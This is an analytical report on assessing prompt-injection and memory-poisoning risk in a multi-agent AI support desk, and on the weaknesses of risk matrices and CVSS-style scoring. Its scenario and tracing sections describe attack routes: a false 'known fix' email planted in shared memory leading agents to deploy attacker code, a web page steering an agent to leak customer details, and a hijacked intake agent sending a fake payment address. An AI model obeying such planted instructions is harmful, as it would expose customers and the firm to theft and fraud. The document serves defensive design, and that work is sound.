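AI models' cyber capabilities have grown faster than forecast. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. Newer models then exceeded that trend as well. The length would nearly triple in a year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second.

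Cheaper models also give more people this ability. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI's long runs on its network tests cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two have downloadable weights, so an attacker can run them without a provider watching. A run costs the same whether or not it succeeds, and the weaker models complete less of the attack. Haigh expects downloadable models as capable as the Astra models during 2027.

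These tests are relevant to the support desk's outer defences, such as the server that holds its stores, though none of them involved poisoning an agent's memory. An analyst in 2025 could reasonably have assumed that only a skilled team would break into that server and edit the saved run state. In FAIR's terms, an unchanged defence that stopped the weakest 80% of attackers then may stop far fewer now. The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

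### Budgets and dates

Supporters of numerical estimates can accept most of this. Brown and Cox object to assigning a single probability to an intelligent attacker's choice, but not to using numbers. They recommend simulation, optimisation and models of how attackers decide. They also criticise the risk matrices that the US government required in grant proposals. A rating of "Moderate likelihood" is just as much a guess about what attackers will do, but it leaves out how many attempts the analyst assumed, how much the attacker could spend, and when the analyst made the guess.

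An analyst can include all of these in a numerical estimate. For example, the analyst could split the support desk's attackers by budget and date the estimate December 2026. The inputs are invented, as before.

| Attacker | Chance of trying within a year | Emails sent | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that the campaign succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist who copies a published attack | 90% | 20 | 0.1% | 2% |
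| Attacker with $1,000 who adapts | 15% | 500 | 1% | 99% |

The chance of at least one successful campaign is about 16%, close to the earlier 17%. But the rarer attacker accounts for about nine tenths of the risk, which a single range would not show. If a new model let the same $1,000 pay for 2,000 emails, or for better ones, the analyst would know which figures to change.

Estimating probabilities also helps the firm choose between defences. A filter that halves the success rate of every email lowers the total probability only from 16% to 15%, because there is still a 92% chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds at 0.5% each. A limit on new senders that restricts each attacker to 20 emails lowers it to about 4%, provided the attacker cannot avoid the limit by using many addresses.

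The weakest input is the 15% chance that an adaptive attacker picks this firm, because there is almost no data on it. In such cases, Brown and Cox advise comparing the options across every probability that could be right. Here the limit on senders is better than the filter if the chance is above about 1.2%, so the owners can choose between the two without knowing whether 15% is correct.

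## The case for starting from the worst outcomes

The weakest number in the support desk's loss estimate was the 15% chance that an adaptive attacker picks this firm. Some security engineers would leave it out. They argue that when nobody can know how likely an attack is, an organisation should identify the outcomes it could not accept, work backwards to find every route to them, and block those routes. This requires a description of what each agent can read, write and do. The firm can check that description against its own software, but it has no comparable way to check an attacker's intentions.

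### A method from the power industry

Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, developed a full method of this kind, called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE). INL designed it to help utilities resist sabotage carried out through their computer systems, according to *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025).

*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells the team to assume that the attacker is already inside, holds every credential, understands the equipment and has all the necessary tools. The work has four phases.

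1. **Consequence prioritisation.** The team sets a threshold, such as an outage that costs more than $1 million to repair, and lists events that would cross it. It drops any that a cyber attack could not cause and ranks the rest by impact.
2. **System-of-systems analysis.** Starting from the equipment that would have to fail, the team works backwards through the systems, suppliers and people involved.
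3. **Consequence-based targeting.** The team plans the attack from the attacker's side and looks for choke points, where many routes come together.
4. **Mitigations and protections.** A protection makes the outcome impossible to cause by cyber means. A mitigation only makes an attack harder, easier to notice or cheaper to recover from.

INL's example of a protection is a separate float switch on a tank whose pump is controlled by a computer. The switch cuts the pump's power when the tank is full, so an attacker who controls the computer still cannot make the tank overflow. At the support desk, a person who approves deployments would be a mitigation, because people make mistakes. A deployment tool that refuses any package missing from a fixed list would be closer to a protection, although it would not stop harmful lines in the firm's own code.

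Like severity scores, the first phase can give a low total to an event that is disastrous on only one criterion. In Freeman and colleagues' worked example, the team rates each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on six criteria, multiplies the ratings by weights from 1 to 3, and adds up the results, for a maximum of 70. A power-plant accident that cost $42 million gets 38 points, or 54%. With the same weights, an event that killed several people but scored zero on the other five criteria would get 10 points, or 14%. One that threatened only to bankrupt the company would get 5 points, or 7%.

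Organisations can change the weights, but a separate threshold for each kind of harm would suit the method's purpose better, because a single unacceptable result could then determine the rating. The support desk's owners might name three such results: an attacker runs code on the live servers, many customers' details are leaked outside the firm, or many bookings become incorrect.

### Tracing what outside text can reach

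For an agent system, a short algorithm can do much of the tracing.

1. Make a node for every outside source, agent, store and dangerous authority.
2. Draw an arrow from an agent to a store for each write and from a store to an agent for each read, using the read-write matrix. Draw arrows from each outside source to the agents that read it, and from each agent to the authority it holds.
3. Mark the outside sources as untrusted and put them in a queue.
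4. Take the first node from the queue and follow its outgoing arrows. Mark every unmarked node they lead to and add it to the end of the queue.
5. Repeat the fourth step until the queue is empty. Outside text can reach any authority that now has a mark.

The algorithm follows each arrow at most once, so it is fast even for large systems. If it also records where each mark came from, the analyst can read off a shortest route. Running it from an authority with the arrows reversed finds everything that could influence that authority.

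This is the result for a customer's email at the support desk as built.

| Arrows from the email | Nodes that receive a mark |
|---|---|
| 1 | Intake agent |
| 2 | All four stores; authority to send replies |
| 3 | Research, coding, operations and coordinator agents |
| 4 | Web requests, code editing, task assignment, deployment credentials |

The operations agent reads nothing directly from outside, but the email is only four steps from its credentials: email → intake agent → long-term memory → operations agent → deployment credentials.

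The analyst can then change the design and run the search again. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Design | Can the email's text reach the operations agent? | Can it affect the live servers? |
|---|---|---|
| As built | Yes, through any store | Yes |
| Agents have only the access their work requires | Yes, through the task board | Yes |
| The task board has fixed fields and no free text | No | Yes, through memory, the coding agent and the repository |
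| The coding agent cannot read the long-term memory | No | Yes, because the research agent reads memory and writes notes for the coding agent |
| A person approves every change before deployment | No | Only if the person approves it |

Restricting access removed many links between agents but did not lengthen the shortest route from the email to the deployment credentials. An analyst checking by eye could easily miss the route in the fourth row. The third and fourth rows also show why the search should end at the unacceptable outcome instead of at the credentials, because the operations agent can be free of outside text and still deploy code that outside text has shaped.

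The answers are reliable only if the list of stores is complete. If the agents' instruction files are in the repository, the coding agent can edit them, and outside text can still reach the operations agent. An agent can also choose a false value in a field with fixed options, so a false "finished" status could trigger a deployment.

*SafeFlow* (2026) describes a defence that runs a similar search while the agents are working. It builds a graph of how untrusted content has passed between agents and looks for a path to a harmful action before the action takes effect. The search rules are fixed, but a language model prepares some of the information they use, so the result can vary between runs.

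OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also recommends tracing the path from low-trust text to a serious effect, then finding the independent boundary that limits that effect. The guide uses "maximum completed effect" to mean the worst outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. For the support desk as built, that outcome is an attacker's code on the live servers, because no person makes a decision along the route.

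### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some quicker tests need no graph. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content telling it to send out the private data. A tool for the code-hosting site GitHub had this combination. It could read bug reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes that revealed what it had read.

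Willison advises removing one of the three instead of relying on a filter. Vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, but he calls that rate a failing grade in web security. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues support his view.

The trifecta covers only theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to other harm. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

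- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs to process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or data, and change state or communicate externally should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval. In Meta's example, an attacker tells an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. The developer could accept email only from trusted senders, keep the assistant away from sensitive data, or have a person check each outgoing message.

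Willison (2025) praised the rule in *New prompt injection papers* but objected that its diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", because an agent can do damage without access to private data. A Meta security researcher replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

Agents that share state can each obey the rule and still break it together. As built, the support desk's intake and research agents each have all three properties, because both can read customers' details in memory. Suppose the firm stops both agents from reading the long-term memory and keeps customers' details out of the other stores.

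| Agent | A: reads outside content directly | B: sensitive systems or data | C: changes state or communicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Yes | No | Yes |
| Research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Operations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinator | No | No | Yes |

No agent now has more than two of the properties. But the intake agent can still save a false "known fix" for the coding agent to read, and the operations agent can deploy the result.

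The remedy is to apply the rule to the connected group. Let A*ᵢ* be true if agent *i* reads outside content directly. Define a wider property, A⁺, that spreads through the stores:

A⁺*ᵢ* = A*ᵢ*, or A⁺*ⱼ* for some agent *j* that writes to a store *i* reads

Every agent the tracing algorithm marked has A⁺. This includes the coding and operations agents, so each has all three properties and needs supervision. Private data spreads in the same way. If one agent copies a customer record into a file, an agent that reads the file can see the record even if it has no access to customer records itself. The analyst should therefore extend B as well, then check every agent that has C.

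A defender of the original rule could say that the coding agent already had A, because its memory contains untrustworthy text. That reading leads to the same result, but the analyst has to trace the text to discover that the agent has A. In Meta's example of a coding agent, the developer filters everything the agent reads by author. Such a filter would not work at the support desk, where the memory lists the intake agent as the author of a customer's claim.

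Checking each session separately can also miss the problem. Meta counts a fresh context window as a new session, but a stored entry carries over into it. The method in Schneider's *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026) ends by checking each type of session against the trifecta. The modified support desk would pass that check, although the method's earlier steps, which follow an attack from one agent to the next, could still reveal the route.

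### Letting information through under control

Removing a data flow can also prevent useful work, since the coding agent needs to know what customers have reported. Information-flow control keeps the data flow but restricts what an agent may do after reading untrusted text.

FIDES, a Microsoft design, puts labels for integrity and confidentiality on every piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine labels with a join, written ⊔, which gives the most restrictive result:

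label of the agent's context = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ*ₙ*

With two integrity levels, one untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted. Ordinary program code, which does not follow instructions injected into a prompt, checks the context's label before each tool call. The support desk might, for example, bar an agent with an untrusted context from editing the repository.

On its own, this rule would stop the coding agent from working on almost any case, because most cases begin with an email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, and the main model receives only the variable's name. If the task requires information from the text, a second model with no tools reads it and answers in a fixed format, such as one of 16 known fault codes. A malicious email could make the second model return the wrong code, but the answer would carry at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, far too few to encode the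 name of the attacker's package.

In CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model writes a plan as a program, a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted content, and an interpreter runs the plan. Text planted in the untrusted content can change a value but cannot add a step to the plan. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks a policy at every tool call.

These designs reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and prompt injections. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. When policies were enforced on both agents, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. Neither comparison measures the full loss, which is the gap between FIDES with policies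 enforced and an agent with no protection.

Newer tests show that how much a defence reduces task completion depends heavily on the model. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that an undefended agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and that attacks succeeded between about a third and half of the time. With CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, most attack success rates were below 3%, but some combinations of model and defence completed only about a quarter of the tasks, while others completed two thirds. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes CaMeL's reduction in task completion as comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only add prompts or filters.

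When text enters a shared store, its labels have to stay with it, or the protection can fail between agents, as CaMeL's did. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes labelling each memory entry, recording its chain of origin, and keeping memory private unless someone explicitly shares it. The firm could then let the coding agent read a customer-derived entry without letting it edit code based on that entry.

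Paraphrasing makes labels harder to maintain. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) proposes a tracker, NeuroTaint, that follows changes of wording, influence on decisions and persistence through memory, as well as copied text. It detected flows from untrusted sources to sensitive actions substantially better than FIDES across 400 test scenarios. But NeuroTaint works offline, so it helps an investigator find a route afterwards and does not block the action.

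FIDES also assumes that users' messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy, and it cannot prevent mistakes a model makes when no one is attacking it. The firm would still have to test code for ordinary errors and control who can change its tool descriptions.

### Three scenarios for the support desk

Writing every scenario in the same form makes it easier to see which outcomes share an attack route. Each scenario's detection point is the earliest place where the firm could reasonably notice the attack. Nobody at the firm currently checks any of these points. The details of the scenarios are invented.

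| | Attacker's code goes live | Customers' details leak | Bookings become wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | An email contains a false "known fix" | A web page tells the research agent to look up similar cases | A visitor types text into a booking form, and it ends up in an error log |
| Stores crossed | Long-term memory, repository, task board | Long-term memory | File workspace, repository, task board |
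| Authority used | Code editing, deployment credentials | Web requests | Code editing, deployment credentials |
| Harm | The attacker steals data and stops the booking service | Many customers' details reach the attacker inside web addresses | A harmful "repair" alters bookings for weeks |
| Reversibility | Staff can rebuild the servers but cannot recall stolen data | None | Partial: old backups lack recent bookings |
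| Detection point | A new package appears in the repository | Unusual addresses appear in the web request log | Bookings stop matching payments |

The first and third scenarios begin in different places, but both need a deployment, so requiring a person's approval at that step addresses both. It does nothing about the leak, which never involves the operations agent. Tracing backwards from the leak also shows that the intake agent can disclose one customer's details in a reply to someone else. The firm could deal with both kinds of leak by storing customers' details in a separate database that these agents cannot search, provided that the case summaries in memory also omit those details.

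### If everything reaches everything

One objection is that reachability alone doesn't help a system's owners decide what to do first. At the support desk as built, three arrows are enough for an email to reach every agent and store, so an analyst relying on reachability would report that everything is in danger.

Many attack routes can pass through the same few points. The firm can protect the live servers by controlling the single deployment step, whereas keeping outside text away from the operations agent as built would mean controlling all four stores or every point where outside text enters. Nagaraja and Bahsi found a similar pattern in their model of a hospital assistant, where many different threats converged on a few main paths and shared choke points.

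This answer works for the support desk, but it depends on the design. If all five agents held deployment credentials and used them in different ways, there might be no single step to control, and the firm would first have to move that authority into one place. Reachability also doesn't distinguish an easy route from a barely workable one, so it can show where to block routes but not which of two separate blocks is more urgent.

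### Money and imagination

No organisation can afford to guard against every worst case. INL acknowledges this in its guides, which describe CCE as triage and leave the final choice to an organisation's leaders. The threshold in the first phase keeps the list of scenarios short, and one control at a choke point can address several of them.

When money is still too short, INL suggests considering how difficult each attack is and whether anyone has already used its techniques. Both are evidence about likelihood, so the method still uses likelihood, but only later, to order a short list of severe outcomes. The owners can decide that an email is an easier way in than a compromised hosting company without estimating a yearly probability for either.

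Controls that are easy to add can also be weaker than they look. Costa and colleagues warn that people who have to confirm many actions tire of it, and Meta notes that a user may approve a warning without reading it. If the support desk deploys 40 changes a day, its approver may soon stop reading them. A fixed list of permitted packages would leave fewer decisions for a person to make.

The last objection is that a team can protect only against outcomes it has thought of. INL says its attack scenarios are not exhaustive. It tells teams to consider human error, equipment failures and natural disasters as well as known attacks, and to bring in experts who have not worked on the analysis. Schneider suggests treating every agent as a possible adversary and writing its goal in one sentence that states who wants what, and with what result. For the intake agent, the sentence might be "As a hijacked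 intake agent, I want to send customers a new payment address, so that their money goes to the attacker."

None of the three scenarios covers that attack, and it needs no deployment. The tracing algorithm can help because it starts from what agents can do rather than from known attacks. It marks the authority to send replies after only two arrows, even if nobody has thought of a fake payment address. The analyst still has to recognise that authority as dangerous, so the search should cover every tool the agents have, including those that seem harmless.

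## Whether ratings put risks in the right order

Organisations usually deal with their highest-rated risks first, so a rating method needs to place greater risks above smaller ones. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) worked out when a risk matrix can do this by comparing its tiers with a numerical measure of risk. He noted that standards bodies had encouraged many organisations to adopt matrices, although little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

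### What a consistent matrix looks like

Suppose likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1. Each hazard is then a point on a square, and its expected loss is likelihood multiplied by impact. A matrix divides the square into cells and colours them green for the lowest tier, red for the highest, and yellow in between. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post, explains the three conditions that Cox thought a matrix should meet:

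- Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell has a higher expected loss than every hazard in a green cell.
- Betweenness: if a hazard's likelihood and impact both rise gradually, it cannot go from green to red without passing through another colour.
- Consistent colouring: hazards with the same expected loss get the same colour.

No matrix can fully meet the third condition, because hazards with the same expected loss, *n*, lie on a downward-sloping curve, likelihood = *n* / impact, while the borders between cells are horizontal or vertical. Cox therefore required consistent colouring only for the red and green cells.

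The same geometry prevents a red cell from sharing an edge with a green one. If they shared an edge, the curve of equal expected loss through the middle of that edge would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it, so some green hazards would have higher expected losses than some red ones. For a similar reason, no cell with the lowest likelihood or the lowest impact can be red. Under all three conditions, a three-by-three matrix can be coloured in only one way.

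| Likelihood | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low | Green | Green | Green |

The bottom row is hard to accept for an agent system because it puts the least likely catastrophes in the lowest tier. The NIST and MAESTRO matrices put these events higher because they give impact more weight than expected loss does. A firm that could not survive an attack might reasonably prefer that weighting, since it would close before better years could offset the loss. But a different weighting does not remove the problem with shared edges. As long as a higher likelihood can make up for a lower impact, hazards of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, which the edges of rectangular cells cannot match.

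Even a consistent matrix can reliably order few pairs of hazards. Only a red hazard and a green one are certain to be in the right order, because the risks rated yellow overlap with those rated red and green. Cox found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs. The figure for the matrix above is slightly higher. If hazards are spread evenly over the square, five ninths are green and one ninth are red, so a random pair contains one of each 2 × 5/9 × 1/9 ≈ 12% of the time. The only consistent four-by-four matrix with three colours has seven green cells and four red ones, which raises the figure to 22%.

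Three of the support desk's four attack surfaces were rated Moderate when likelihood was rated specifically for the worst credible harm. The owner could not use the tiers to decide which of the three to protect first.

### When the order comes out backwards

A matrix can also rank risks wrongly. Cox's example uses a two-by-two matrix, split at 0.5 on each axis. A hazard is Low if its likelihood and impact are both below 0.5, High if both are above it, and Medium otherwise. Suppose likelihood falls as impact rises, with likelihood = 0.75 − impact.

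| Impact | Likelihood | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

The Low hazard has more than twice the expected loss of either Medium hazard. Every Low hazard on the line has an expected loss above 0.125, while every Medium hazard on the line has an expected loss below 0.125.

If hazards are spread evenly along the line, a third are Low and two thirds are Medium. Two hazards chosen at random have different ratings 4/9 of the time, and the matrix puts all of those pairs in the wrong order. In the remaining 5/9, the ratings are the same and the analyst has to guess. An analyst using such a matrix, which Cox called "worse than useless", therefore gets the order right only 5/18 of the time, or 28%, compared with 50% from tossing a coin.

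Failures in agent systems often have this kind of negative correlation. At the support desk, a customer's email reaches the intake agent in one step but needs several more to affect the live servers, so the more harmful outcome is less likely. Least privilege is meant to create this pattern, so a carefully designed system may suit a matrix less well than one in which every agent can do everything.

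Attackers weaken any negative correlation between likelihood and impact, because they are more likely to attempt attacks that pay well. In a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, a professional information company, Cox wrote that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and impact rise together, but that negative correlation may be common in practice. A firm using a matrix would have to estimate both values as numbers to find out which correlation its own risks have, and it would then no longer need the matrix.

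### Faults in matrices that people use

Krisper gives an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the second gets a higher severity rating, so its risk is rated High and the first leak's is rated Medium. Over a week, however, the first leak spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

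Agents can produce the same pattern because software errors recur. If the intake agent revealed one customer's record in each of five replies a day, it would expose about 1,800 records in a year, more than a single theft of 1,000. An analyst who rated each leak separately by size could easily rank the theft as the greater risk.

The fuel example depends on what Krisper calls range compression, in which very different values get the same rating. NIST's Moderate level runs from 21 to 79. If those scores were proportions, two risks rated Moderate for both likelihood and impact could differ fourteenfold in expected loss.

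Several of the 24 faults Krisper lists concern the factors that go into a rating. A factor with the same value for every risk cannot help rank them. This happened when the SSVC draft gave the whole support desk one agentic impact level. Some engineering methods also lower a risk's score if the failure is easy to detect, although detecting a failure doesn't make it less harmful. Raters also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which crowds more risks into the middle. Krisper acknowledges that numerical methods can include irrelevant or correlated factors as well, but statistical tests can then help find them.

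Published matrices often have these faults. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, summarises a review by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. They selected 30 papers from the oil and gas industry that recommended a risk matrix and showed one. Most of the papers they examined did not colour the cells consistently, and some red cells represented smaller risks than yellow ones. In one kind of matrix they describe, every loss above $20 million gets the top score, so a loss just over $20 million counts the same as a $50 billion one, which is roughly what BP lost from the 2010 Macondo blowout.

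They also found that the order of risks can depend on whether higher or lower scores are worse. Higher scores were worse in 25 of the papers, and lower scores were worse in five. Suppose risk A has the highest of five likelihood levels and the lowest of five impact levels, while risk B is in the middle on both. If 5 is the worst level, A scores 1 × 5 = 5 and B scores 3 × 3 = 9, so B is the greater risk. If 1 is the worst level, A and B still score 5 and 9, but the lower score is now worse, so A is the greater risk. Changing the limits of the categories could also reorder the risks.

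### What better design can fix

When the evidence is thin, defenders of matrices can fairly reply that analysts are often too unsure of their estimates for this lost precision to matter. For the false "known fix", the 90% range for successful attacks ran from about one a century to one a year. Rounding to the nearest tier may add little error compared with that hundredfold range. But this uncertainty does not justify an inconsistent colouring or a top category with no upper limit, both of which an organisation can correct at no cost.

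A second reply is that Cox studied the mathematics of matrices, while organisations mostly use them to communicate. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested how well people understand them in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. In the first, 1,426 people chosen to match the UK population by age and sex saw information about flood risks in one of four formats: an ordinary matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph. They then answered questions such as which of two measures had reduced a risk more.

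The matrices were not always better than the paragraph. One difficulty is that labels from 1 to 5 make the steps between likelihood levels look equal. In the UK's National Risk Register, which the experiments used as a model, each level represents a chance five times greater than the level below. The second experiment also tested the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which helped people understand the matrix. Larger cells for larger risks helped too, but less. None of the changes affected people's preference for reducing a flood's impact over reducing its likelihood.

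These results support using better labels, but they do not show that matrices rank risks correctly, because Sutherland and colleagues tested whether people understood existing ratings. Their participants were members of the public, so the benefit could be larger or smaller for a security team.

Unequal steps can also improve the ranking. If each level on both axes covers values five times higher than the level below, an analyst can add the two level numbers to get a rough order of expected loss. Each cell then covers a 25-fold range, so two risks whose totals differ by at least two are always in the right order. The order is the same whichever direction the levels are numbered. Every level needs an upper limit and a lower limit above zero, and the analyst still has to put each risk in the right cell.

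### Whether raters agree

Two analysts may put the same risk in different cells of a risk matrix, or answer a scoring system's questions differently. Severity scores are supposed to prevent this by defining each answer. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS to rate common kinds of software flaw with version 3.1. Even for some of the most widespread flaws, they disagreed about the attack vector, whether the attack requires a user to do something, and Scope, which records whether the harm spreads to other systems.

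Changing any one of these answers can move a flaw into a different severity band. A flaw that anyone can easily exploit over a network, with High harm to confidentiality only, scores 7.5, which is High. The score falls to 6.5 if a rater decides that a user has to take part, or to 6.2 if the rater decides instead that the attacker needs local access. Both are Medium. Disagreement about Scope matters most for shared state, where harm usually spreads. CVSS 4.0 dropped Scope, so these results do not measure how well raters agree on the newer version.

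Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave a different severity. The study was designed to give each person four flaws, so if one changed severity was enough to count, and changes were independent, about a quarter of the individual ratings would have changed. This is still a lot for a system meant to give the same result whoever uses it.

Wunder and colleagues found that the inconsistency had more to do with CVSS itself than with the raters' experience or their knowledge of its documentation, which 30% of them had never read. Training alone may not solve the problem. Participants said that about ten people usually take part in an assessment, so an organisation's scores may be more consistent than one person's. Although 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% found it useful.

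Earlier studies also found that severity ratings vary. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of 384 people by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of ratings fell in a different severity band from the one in the US National Vulnerability Database. In a 2020 study by Allodi and colleagues, security students and professionals were more accurate than computer science students, but their scores also varied widely.

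### Language models as raters

The National Vulnerability Database published 40,009 flaws in 2024 and fell far behind in analysing them, which gives organisations a practical reason to let language models do the scoring. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose all eight CVSS 3.1 settings for more than 31,000 flaws from their written descriptions. The table compares GPT-5, the best model overall, with a baseline that always picks the most common answer.

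| Setting | GPT-5 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| Attack vector | 88.0% | 72.7% |
| Privileges required | 71.6% | 49.5% |
| User interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% |

A score depends on all the settings together. If GPT-5's errors on these six settings were independent, it would get all six right for only 28% of flaws. The true share is probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster in the flaws with the vaguest descriptions.

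The models made many of the same mistakes, so combining their answers helped only slightly. Jafarikhah and colleagues blame descriptions that are ambiguous or leave out important context. Newer models may score better, but no model can reliably recover a fact missing from the description.

The study also treated the published scores as correct, even though people disagree about such scores. A model that matched the published scores perfectly would reproduce the human raters' mistakes. A model can give the same answer every time and still put risks in the wrong order.

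### Four schemes and 56 attacks

Agreement between raters is of little use if a scheme gives nearly every attack the same score. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested for this problem by rating 56 attacks on language models with DREAD, CVSS, the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology and SSVC. They chose eight attacks of each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoning, and methods for copying a model.

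The ratings varied little between attacks, although schemes with more general factors separated them somewhat better. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many of the factors do not suit attacks on language models. These results are consistent with the compressed scores in AIVSS and the clustered scores in the attack trees for a hospital assistant.

Three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, produced the ratings. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the models' answers, rounded the results, and reviewed the reasoning themselves. If the models gave middling answers when they were unsure, the ratings would cluster even if the schemes could separate the attacks. Averaging would also hide some of the models' disagreement.

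Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method on nine software flaws that people had already rated, and they describe the results as closely aligned. The models matched every human answer on seven of the nine flaws for CVSS, but on only one for SSVC. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original ratings, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw. That could explain the two cases in which the models no longer rated a flaw as under active attack, but it is less convincing for disagreements about how much control an attack gives.

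The study also had no independent measure of how dangerous the 56 attacks were. If the attacks were similarly dangerous, similar scores would be correct. The results give reason to doubt the four schemes, but they do not show that any of them ranks attacks wrongly.

### Expert votes against recorded incidents

Real incidents can provide an independent measure of risk. OWASP (2026) used them for the first time in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort them by type of risk. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that the incidents counted for 25% of the ranking and a vote by practitioners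 for 75%, because the project's leaders did not want one year of noisy data to outweigh practitioners' judgment.

| Risk | Practitioners' vote | Incident record | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Close to the incident record | Close to the vote | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (too much power to act) | Agrees with the incident record | Agrees with the vote | 6 | 3 |
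| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 9 | 7 |

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". It argues, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the same argument could justify a high rating for any risk that experts fear and rarely see. To test it, OWASP would need to compare well-defended systems with poorly defended ones. The classifiers may also have counted some prompt injections as the harm they led to. If planted text makes an agent leak data, for example, the public record may mention only the leak.

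The low count had little effect on the final list. Under a simple weighted average of its positions in the vote and the data, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 and ranked below sensitive information disclosure. Prompt injection stayed first, so OWASP must have combined the two differently.

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's post, the widest gap was for misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output that a person or program relies on. Practitioners may underestimate it because they still picture a chatbot misleading a reader, whereas an agent can act on its own false statement. A workshop of security staff could put such errors in too low a tier because they involve no attack, which is also why STRIDE tends to miss them.

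The incident record is also an imperfect standard, because it counts only what people noticed and reported and doesn't show how many systems were exposed or how much harm each incident did. A risk that causes many small incidents will rank above one that causes a few disasters. The OWASP list covers models used as components of an application, and OWASP covers agents with tools and lasting memory in a separate agentic list, so the 2026 comparison provides little direct evidence about shared state.

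### What a decisive test would need

To find out which method ranks risks best, researchers would have several independent teams rate the same systems with each method before anyone knew the outcomes. They would then measure the losses and count how many pairs of risks each method had put in the right order. The comparison should include simpler alternatives, such as an expert's unaided ranking and a ranking by impact alone, because a complicated method might do better than chance and still not be worth the effort.

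Checking whether ratings correctly order the rare events that matter most would take a great deal of data. Suppose one risk has a 1% chance of happening at a given firm each year and another has a 2% chance. Researchers would need records covering about 2,300 firm-years for each risk to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No existing collection of incidents from agents with shared memory is close to that size.

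Even a correct ranking of risks is not enough to decide how to spend money, because the cost of each defence also matters. Cox pointed out that the categories in a risk matrix cannot be used to allocate resources effectively. A better test would be to give each team the same budget, have it choose defences using its assigned method, and compare the remaining losses.

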